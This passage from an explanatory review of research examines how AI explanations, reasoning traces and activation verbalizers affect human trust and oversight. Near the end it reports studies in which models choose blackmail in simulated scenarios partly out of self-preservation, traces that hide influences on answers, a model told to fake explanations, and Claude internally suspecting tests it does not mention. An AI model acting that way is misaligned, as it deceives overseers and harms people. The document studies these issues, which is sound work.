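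When Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions, much of the increase seemed to come from wrong ones. They interpret this as reduced discernment, but they had not planned the comparison and did not test it statistically. A lower bar for accepting advice could produce the same pattern, as the bell curves show. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) report a similar result in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a pilot study of lending decisions. Telling people the expected profit from each option made them rely more on the AI, especially when it was wrong. Jakubik and colleagues conclude that people became worse at distinguishing right from wrong advice, but they call these findings preliminary.

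The evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept advice is fairly good. The evidence that they make people worse at telling right advice from wrong is suggestive at best, and none of these experiments shows that ordinary explanations make people better at it. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, readers can't use them to tell the two apart.

Explanations can help when they contain signs of whether an answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people used a language model's responses to answer questions with definite answers. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. But people relied less on incorrect responses when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mishra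 and colleagues treat the effect of contradictions as an exception to the usual finding, because it reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers. Readers can check a claim against a source, and a contradiction shows them that something has gone wrong. If a model's explanations became more consistent without its answers becoming more accurate, readers would therefore lose a useful warning.

### Innovation proposals and nursing schedules

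Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public whose decisions had no consequences for them. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, used real submissions and experienced evaluators. In the abstract of a November 2026 talk for TECHNIS, a webinar series on innovation, co-author Charles Ayoubi describes 228 evaluators who accepted or rejected 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written explanations. An independent group of experts set the standard for a correct decision.

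The recommendations improved decisions when given without explanations. With explanations, evaluators followed the recommendations more often, but the improvement disappeared, according to passages from the study that Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The explanations had the most influence when the model recommended rejection, and evaluators turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

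The study attributes this to fewer "productive overrides", cases in which evaluators correctly reject the model's advice. It explains the drop by saying that evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. That would be impaired discrimination, but evaluators who had merely become more compliant would also make fewer productive overrides. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether *mistaken* overrides also fell, and by how much. Evaluators also seem to have lowered their standard for acceptance more for advice they should have rejected than for advice they should have accepted, so a general tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

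Earlier accounts of the experiment were less negative. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the explained recommendations overrode them more often. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) said only that explanations "may" lead people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. The conclusion has changed between versions, which is a reason to treat the latest one as tentative. The standard for judging recommendations is also less secure than in the other experiments. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a "wrong" recommendation here is one that the experts disagreed with.

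Explanations do not always increase acceptance. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a scheduling program with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants and planned shifts in their jobs. Each participant saw six suggested schedule changes with explanations and six without, in random order, and accepted or declined each. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions also barely changed, although they generally liked having the explanations.

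Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice, and a smaller share looking at the schedule, when the advice came with explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants felt less need to verify the advice by hand. If so, the explanations may have had a weak form of their usual effect without changing any decisions.

With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a real effect on acceptance. An increase of 4.7 percentage points, the size found for right advice in the used-car experiment, would be less than a third of one suggestion out of six. The reported acceptance figures combine good and bad suggestions, so they do not show whether the planners became better or worse at telling them apart.

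The difference has other plausible causes. Most participants knew the task well and may have had firm opinions about a schedule before reading the advice. The explanations were also only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The program chose its suggestions by scoring schedules for problems like overstaffing and rule violations, and each explanation named the problem that the change would reduce most. A planner could check that claim against the schedule on the same screen.

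## Reasoning traces and written justifications for exam answers people could not check

The hospital planners could compare an explanation with the schedule in front of them. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) instead wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates recruited online mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes.

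The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something closer to a summary of this text, but R1's traces are available in full, so Palod and colleagues could show people what the model had written.

Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 fee. Someone who accepted every answer, or rejected every answer, would be right half the time. Higher accuracy here therefore can't come from deference alone, though it could with the used cars, where the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

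### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The fourth group saw an argument by DeepSeek V3, a different model from R1, that the answer was correct. The fifth saw text by V3 that gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not be.

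One problem asked for the value of this integral:

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The solution relies on x² cos x having the same value at *x* and −*x*. Replacing *x* with −*x* doesn't change the integral's value, but it turns the factor 1/(1 + eˣ) into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and these two factors add up to 1. Twice the integral is therefore the integral of x² cos x, which can be found using integration by parts.

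R1's trace contains this argument, but derives the trick twice and ends with several lines about formatting the answer. V3's justification presents the same argument once, in order. The solution has no mistakes, so V3's case against the answer mostly lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as a sign error that would lead to π²/4 + 2.

### Who accepted what

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Wrong answers as a share of those accepted |
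|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness".

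The table's last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the chance that an answer is wrong given that someone has accepted it. It was highest for people who saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell whether an answer was correct without more information. That is probably true, but the other groups came from the same population, so if they did better, the explanations presumably helped them.

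The summaries, like the arguments on both sides, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though by smaller margins. The paper describes only the arguments as doing this. Arguments on both sides had the highest likelihood ratio, with the trace close behind, but the order reverses on the odds measure used for the car experiment. The odds of accepting a right answer were 2.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong one for people who saw traces, 2.4 times for people who saw both sides, and 1.3 times for people who saw only the answer.

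None of these differences is secure. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and the percentages for two of the groups fit 24 people better than 25. The 14.6-point effect of traces on right answers would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points if every judgment were independent. But each person contributed four judgments to each rate, and half of the judgments in each rate are about the same two problems, which everyone saw. Even if the judgments were independent, the rise in the likelihood ratio from 1.11 to 1.44 could easily be due to chance.

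If anything, the results suggest that traces are somewhat informative. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged R1's answer correctly 80.0 percent of the time with no explanation, so some people evidently could check. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7 percent of the time with only the answer, 56.7 percent with two-sided arguments and 58.9 percent with the trace. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people unsure of their own ability, but this subgroup did slightly better with the trace.

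It's unclear what these people could have learned from text they couldn't check. They may have responded to its length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, found that R1's correct traces tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones. A long, meandering trace might therefore have made readers doubt a wrong answer even if they couldn't find the mistake.

Even the highest likelihood ratio here is low. With half of the answers right, an endorsement from someone who had read both sides raised the chance that the answer was right from 50 to 59 percent.

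### A justification with higher ratings than the trace

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation answered yes or no when asked whether "the AI reasoning" had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided justifications, 72.4 percent of the two-sided arguments, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces.

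This is the firmest result in the study. Even if each participant had given all eight explanations the same rating, so that a group of 25 people gave only 25 independent ratings, the gap between 83.0 and 56.5 percent would still be about twice its standard error.

Yet the one-sided justification cannot be a report of how R1 reached its answer, because V3 wrote it without access to R1's trace or internal calculations. V3 received only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why that answer was correct. It would have received the same material if R1 had reached that answer by a different route or by guessing.

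V3's text could still match R1's method by coincidence. This is quite likely when the answer is right and there is one standard way to get it, as with the integral. When the answer is wrong, R1 made a mistake somewhere, and readers will not learn where from a text written to justify the answer as correct. At best, the text might happen to contain the same mistake.

Participants' ratings hardly reflected this difference. People called the one-sided justification helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. They called traces helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. These figures are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

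Participants who answered "yes" may have believed that the text described R1's process, or they may have meant only that they now understood the problem or found the text easy to read. The question encouraged the first interpretation by calling every kind of text "the AI reasoning". If that is what participants meant, 83.0 percent is roughly the rate at which they accepted false accounts of R1's process. It may be a little too high, because some justifications of right answers will have matched R1's method.

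Participants also accepted answers more often when they rated the explanation highly, especially when it was a trace. They accepted 86.7 percent of R1's answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they did not. But they were less accurate when they found it helpful, at 55.8 percent compared with 66.7 percent. Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right. However, these feelings were not randomly assigned, and participants who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have rated the trace unhelpful for that reason.

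### Whether the trace is a report either

R1's trace is more likely to describe how it reached its answer than a justification written by another model. R1 wrote the trace before the answer, and the text it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next. But a model can write out steps it doesn't need and leave out things that influenced it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for unneeded steps in the reasoning traces of R1 and another model. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final multiple-choice answer from its internal activations, and applied it at many points along each trace. For comparison, they used a separate language model to read the same portion of the trace and classify whether R1 had settled on an answer.

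On general-knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often predict R1's answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. In one of these traces, about a term from history, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A reader would see deliberation that apparently did not affect the answer.

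On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probe started near chance, and its predictions improved at about the same rate as those of the model reading the text. This suggests that R1 was using the text to work out the answer. JEE problems also take several steps, so the traces in the exam study may have been similarly faithful, but Boppana and colleagues did not test them. They found that reconsiderations and reversals were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the probe was less confident. If the same holds for exam problems, visible hesitation is another genuine sign that readers could have noticed.

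A reasoning trace that affects a model's answer can still omit something else that influenced it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using six kinds of hints. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 percent for R1.

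These figures depend heavily on the method used to judge whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. The omissions are still real, and a reader who sees only the trace cannot notice them. Text written after the trace may omit the hint more often. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answer texts.

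*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* adds that R1's final answer does not always follow from its trace. The traces in the exam study may therefore have been only partial reports of R1's process, and the one-sided justifications could not be reports of it at all. Yet the group that read the justifications called them helpful more often than a separate group called the traces helpful. Even with a completely faithful trace, a reader would have to work out which steps had mattered.

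### Explanations that a model was told to fake

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to misdescribe itself, which the exam study never did with a model. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with the help of assistants. Each person read 11 responses to each of two article snippets. In some, GPT-3.5 explained how it chose the headline, and in others it followed an instruction to give "a completely fake explanation" that differed from its actual logic.

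Participants first saw the responses one at a time and rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust this assistant" on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4, and trust did not differ significantly between types of response, including those with fake explanations (p = 0.60).

When they then ranked some of the responses side by side, the differences were clear. They ranked fake explanations below those GPT-3.5 had given without being told to lie, but above a headline that came only with an assurance that the assistant had thought deeply about it.

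These results don't establish that people can recognize an unfaithful explanation when they have a faithful one beside it, because nobody checked whether the supposedly genuine explanations were faithful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation. GPT-3.5 may have had no usable information about how it had produced a headline. In that case, it made up both kinds of explanation, and people gave equal ratings to two kinds of unfaithful explanation.

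Participants may also have ranked the fake explanations lower simply because they were bad explanations, regardless of whether they reflected the model's process. In one version of the fake condition, the model had to justify its headline by referring to unrelated headlines picked at random, and participants listed irrelevant information among their reasons for distrusting a response. Side-by-side comparison helps when the unfaithful explanation is also the less plausible one, but it would not help against a human simulator, which gives the answers its audience expects.

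### Trust that follows the verdict

To measure how much the quality of reasoning matters to readers, researchers have to vary it separately from the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgments. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers one everyday scenario (an image and a short description), step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4, and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the people who had labeled the scenario.

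Half of the participants saw a correct verdict and half an incorrect one. Within each half, the reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

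| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Trust, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict | Trust, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

A correct verdict raised trust by an average of 1.8 points across the four kinds of reasoning. Sound reasoning raised it by about 0.7 points compared with flawed reasoning. A system that invented details but reached a correct verdict earned more trust (3.02) than one that reasoned soundly but reached an incorrect verdict (1.97). Trust and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (0.82).

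Park and colleagues treat this as a failure of scrutiny. That seems too harsh for the trust question, which asked about letting the system make moral judgments unsupervised. Someone who thinks the system has just called an unacceptable act acceptable has an excellent reason to say no, even if its argument is tidy. The result is more worrying when people can't judge the verdict, as with the exam answers or the diamond in the vault, because they would lack the cue that guided them most.

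The error reports come closer to measuring whether people endorsed the reasoning itself. When the verdict was correct, 96 percent of people found no error in sound reasoning and 45 percent found none in reasoning that contradicted itself, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. When the verdict was incorrect, the shares were 73 and 18 percent, a ratio of 4.1.

People who disagreed with a verdict had mainly become stricter about the reasoning behind it. They also reported far more errors in sound reasoning, and on the odds measure they were no better at telling sound reasoning from contradictory reasoning than people who saw a correct verdict. Some of these false alarms were sensible guesses, since a conclusion that looks wrong suggests an earlier mistake.

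Missing steps were the hardest flaw to catch. Participants were only 1.4 times as likely to find no error in sound reasoning as in reasoning with a step removed, whether or not the verdict was correct. Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but no sentence shows that a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six current models.

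These flaws all make an argument less sound, and participants had the image and description to check against. An unfaithful explanation need not contain any of them. V3's account of the integral was complete, consistent and mathematically correct, but it wasn't a report of what R1 had done. People would therefore probably catch unfaithful explanations less often than they caught the planted errors.

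Wording alone could lower those rates. The researchers had GPT-4 insert words such as "definitely" or "might" into the same flawed reasoning. Across the three kinds of flaw, participants caught an average of 50.4 percent of the errors in hedged reasoning and 40.5 percent in confident reasoning. Their trust in the system barely changed.

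## Readers' attempts to tell which reasoning steps mattered

A reader can check every step of a reasoning trace, find no error, and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Only some steps affect what the model writes next, and the text doesn't show which ones. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reports that human readers fail to identify them. The evidence is an earlier experiment in which three of the paper's four authors asked 80 graduates to pick out the sentence that had influenced a later one. The graduates were right 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

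### Deleting one sentence and regenerating another

The researchers needed a right answer for each question, so they defined influence by a deletion test. They used traces that DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept everything else up to a chosen later sentence, and had the model write that sentence again. A language model then rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and role. If the two differed significantly, the deleted sentence counted as influential.

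The researchers set each model to always pick its most probable next word and used the same hardware throughout, so any change in the later sentence came from the deletion rather than chance.

Each question highlighted a target sentence and listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target began when the model rewrote it without the influential sentence.

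The right answer could be a sentence with no information about the problem, such as "let me break this down step by step" in a problem about sprints. In a similar question, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file when her computer restarts 40 percent of the way through, and she has to start again. Qwen restated this, wrote "First, let me break down the problem into parts", described the parts, and then wrote a question about whether starting again means losing all the progress so far. Participants had to say which earlier sentence had led to that question. At least half chose the sentence that restated the restart. The right answer was the sentence about breaking down the problem, because without it Qwen did not write the question about lost progress at that point.

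### Wrong answers that readers shared

Each participant answered 50 questions, which gave 4,000 responses in total. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent.

A reader who chooses a sentence endorses a claim about how the trace came about, so the likelihood ratio of endorsement applies here too. People chose the influential sentence 29.0 percent of the time and each of the three wrong options 23.7 percent of the time on average, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. The other ratios in this table come from the same calculation.

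| Whose choice | Right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all traces | 29.0% | 1.2 |
| Individuals, DeepSeek R1's traces | 37.8% | 1.8 |
| Individuals, Qwen3-32B's traces | 20.9% | 0.8 |
| Most popular choice, where at least half agreed | 40% | 2.0 |

People did worse than guessing on Qwen's traces, so they must have systematically favored some of the wrong options. The researchers found nothing about the participants that predicted their scores. Those with a technical background averaged 28 percent and the others 30 percent. People familiar with reasoning traces averaged 29 percent and the 12 who were not averaged 30 percent, though those who were familiar with them may not have practiced predicting deletions. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and people who expected to do well scored no better.

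Participants often made the same mistakes. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the 80 participants chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing independently. The shared choice was wrong on 15 of those 25 questions, an accuracy of 40 percent. The paper's abstract gives 42 percent, but 42 percent of 25 is not a whole number.

The shared choices were still right more often than the average individual's, but with so few questions, random guesses would get at least 10 of 25 right about 7 percent of the time. Agreement among these readers was weak evidence that they were right, which is a problem for using panels to correct individual errors.

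### What the deletion test counts as influence

Unless the deletion test identifies the sentences that mattered, these scores don't show that people misunderstood the traces. The download question gives a reason to doubt that it does. After the researchers deleted the sentence about breaking the problem into parts, the model's new text began "Let me break it down step by step". The test counted this as a change, although the model had put the missing sentence back a little later. The deletion may only have postponed the question about lost progress, and nothing in the published example suggests that it altered the solution.

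Other published questions have a similar flaw. In one, the trace calculates a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. After a deletion, the model starts to calculate the same quantity using 0.25. The test treated this as a significantly different step, although both methods give 4. Most participants got that question right, so the flaw doesn't always lower readers' scores.

Always picking the most probable word also makes the test sensitive to near-ties. Suppose a model has a 51 percent chance of continuing with a check and a 49 percent chance of continuing with a calculation, and a deletion reverses these figures. The model will write a different sentence, although the deletion shifted the probabilities by only two percentage points. The test would miss a much larger effect, such as a deletion that lowered the chance of a check from 95 to 55 percent.

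In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning trace is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer. They have the model continue many times from the same point and compare how often each outcome occurs. Models often repeat a removed idea, so the researchers also keep resampling until the idea stays out of the trace before measuring what difference its absence makes.

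The deletion test can also miss sentences that the model uses. The arithmetic problem itself describes Carla's restart, so the model still has that fact after losing the sentence that repeats it. To account for repeated information, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step in two ways. They slightly change the numbers in a step but keep the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the model needs that step. They then make the same comparison with the earlier steps also altered, which shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer without their support. A step that fails the first test because the same information appears elsewhere may still pass the second.

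Tests that corrupt steps instead of deleting them can also mislead. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model worked solutions to GSM8K problems and introduced errors into the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The larger drop mostly showed that the model copied the stated answer, and gave little evidence of where the important reasoning was.

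The participants who chose the sentence about Carla's restart had identified the fact the target sentence was about. They may have followed the argument and misjudged only how a deletion would change the model's wording. But they had instructions to look for that kind of change, and the hint repeated the deleted sentence almost word for word. They apparently looked for logical support anyway, as most readers of a trace probably would.

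### Other measures of a step's role

Some later work makes "let me break this down" a more plausible answer than it looks. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces by a smaller model trained on R1's output. They had the model continue 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared its final answers when the sentence was kept with its answers when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. Sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps affected the answer more than calculations did, perhaps because the plan had already determined which calculations would follow. But sentences that chose a particular method also counted as plans, so this doesn't show that a stock phrase has the same effect. The problems were also much harder than those in the reading experiment.

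Bogdan and colleagues also measured the influence of one sentence on another, which is what participants in the reading experiment had to judge. They did this by resampling the trace and, separately, by preventing the model from drawing on a given sentence and recording how its predictions for later sentences changed. The average correlation between the two sets of results was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, someone who knew which sentences mattered by one method could do badly on a test based on the other.

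On easy arithmetic, individual steps may hardly affect the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, 3.9 percent of these changes led to a wrong answer on GSM8K, the source of the problems in the reading experiment, compared with 40.9 percent on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The graduates read traces from R1 and Qwen, not Gemma, but if those models behave similarly, many of the "influential" sentences probably influenced the wording of the trace and not the answer.

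According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), models do not use most of the erroneous steps in their reasoning traces to derive the final answer. A reader who correctly identifies a mistake may therefore have found one that did not affect the answer.

Steps that look important can also have little effect. Macar and colleagues studied simulated scenarios in which a model decides to blackmail someone. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. Zhao and colleagues found that some self-checks in mathematical reasoning also had almost no effect on the answer. Steps with so little effect made up more than 30 percent of all steps on one set of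 mathematics problems, even for Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model.

These experiments didn't ask people which steps they thought had mattered. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, did collect human judgments and compared them with a different measure of influence. They object that editing a step out of the written trace may leave its content stored in the model's parameters. They instead adjusted the parameters to remove the content of one step, then asked the question again without letting the model write out any reasoning. They rated a step as more important the more the model's confidence in its original answer fell.

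People rated on a five-point scale how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer. These ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the steps' measured importance, or 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues left out steps whose removal made the model more confident in its answer. This supports the broader claim that readers are poor judges of which steps matter, without relying on the deletion test. But a step can support an answer without having led the model to it, so people might have given different ratings if asked how much each step influenced the answer.

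### Whether the text contains the information

Readers might do badly because they overlook clues in a trace, or because it contains few clues to find. Levy and colleagues think a trace works more like stored data than like a report. They illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but that list doesn't show how it combined them. The program could also add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract the 10 before using it. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who assumed those were the values used in the calculation would be wrong about every one, although the program needed them all. This thought experiment does not show that models' traces contain such codes.

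In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI readers could tell from the text which reasoning steps mattered. They measured how much each step changed the chance that a model would reach its original final answer, estimated from 50 continuations from each point. In one trace, two similar sentences each suggested that the model had made an error. One had no effect on that chance, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

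Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone. The best untrained model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training raised scores to about half of that maximum when the traces ended in a wrong answer, but only to between 10 and 20 percent of it when the answer was right. Most of these tests used traces from a very small model, but the results still suggest that the graduates' difficulty was not limited to human readers and that more careful reading would help only to a limited extent.

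A model's activations seem to contain more information about which steps mattered than its written reasoning does. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) called a step important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, judged at most 60 percent of steps correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Small programs trained on the activations judged at least 80 percent correctly. Training explains part of this gap, since programs trained on the text did better than Gemini but worse than those trained on activations. Nikankin and colleagues had labeled the steps with a method based on the model's internals, which could favor the programs trained on activations, so they repeated the test with other labels.

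## Written descriptions of a model's internal activations

A model's activations may hold information that its written reasoning leaves out, but they are lists of thousands of numbers that people can't read. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in the activations of another model, called the target, and describes them in ordinary language. It is the closest existing counterpart to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the SmartVault, because it is meant to express what one model represents in terms that people understand. Like the reporter, it can give a description that reads well and fits the situation but isn't true of the target.

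### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built verbalizers for several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the target, trained for opposite tasks. Let *h* be the target's activation at one layer while it processes one token (a word or part of a word). The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe a vector, with *h* inserted at a marked place, and writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives the passages, but not *h* or the original text, and outputs an estimate *ĥ* of *h*.

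Success means that *ĥ* is close to *h*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its numbers to bring its estimates nearer to the real activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, becoming more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor gets close. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the public announcement of the method, calls the whole sequence a round trip. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score it as follows:

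fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The Claude autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

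This score does not require the text to be readable or related to the meaning of *h*. In some early runs, the text became garbled as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They then trained the verbalizer to produce its answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. A further penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting from readable text. So the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's thinking from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been given the text but not the activations.

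*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, another 2026 study, tested how much depends on this start. Some of its autoencoders began with plausible guesses, which fit the text, and others with implausible ones, such as the claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. If good reconstruction required sensible descriptions, training should have corrected the bad start. Plausibility rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent in the autoencoders that started with implausible guesses, and it fell from 21 to 7.6 percent in those that started with plausible ones. The paper calls guesses implausible rather than false because a strange guess might still be true of the computation. The results may not hold at larger scale, and they fit poorly with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude.

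### What the Claude descriptions got right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could work out beforehand what an activation should contain. In all five, the descriptions became more informative over training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, which was the most obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

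The descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were correct more often than claims that appeared only once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for themes and repeated claims when they read the descriptions.

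The researchers could establish these rules of thumb only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims that Claude suspected a trap or meant to mislead someone can't be checked this way. The researchers looked for indirect support for one such claim, that Claude believed it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use, and less often when prompts were more realistic. The descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers pushed Claude's activations toward or away from a "this is a test" direction. On seven of 16 tests, more than 5 percent of transcripts had descriptions that mentioned testing even though Claude never wrote about it.

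If a description doesn't mention that Claude suspects a test, that is weak evidence that Claude suspected nothing. In one scenario that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they doubt that anyone has shown this state to be a belief. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all the changes the researchers made in the same way as a belief would.

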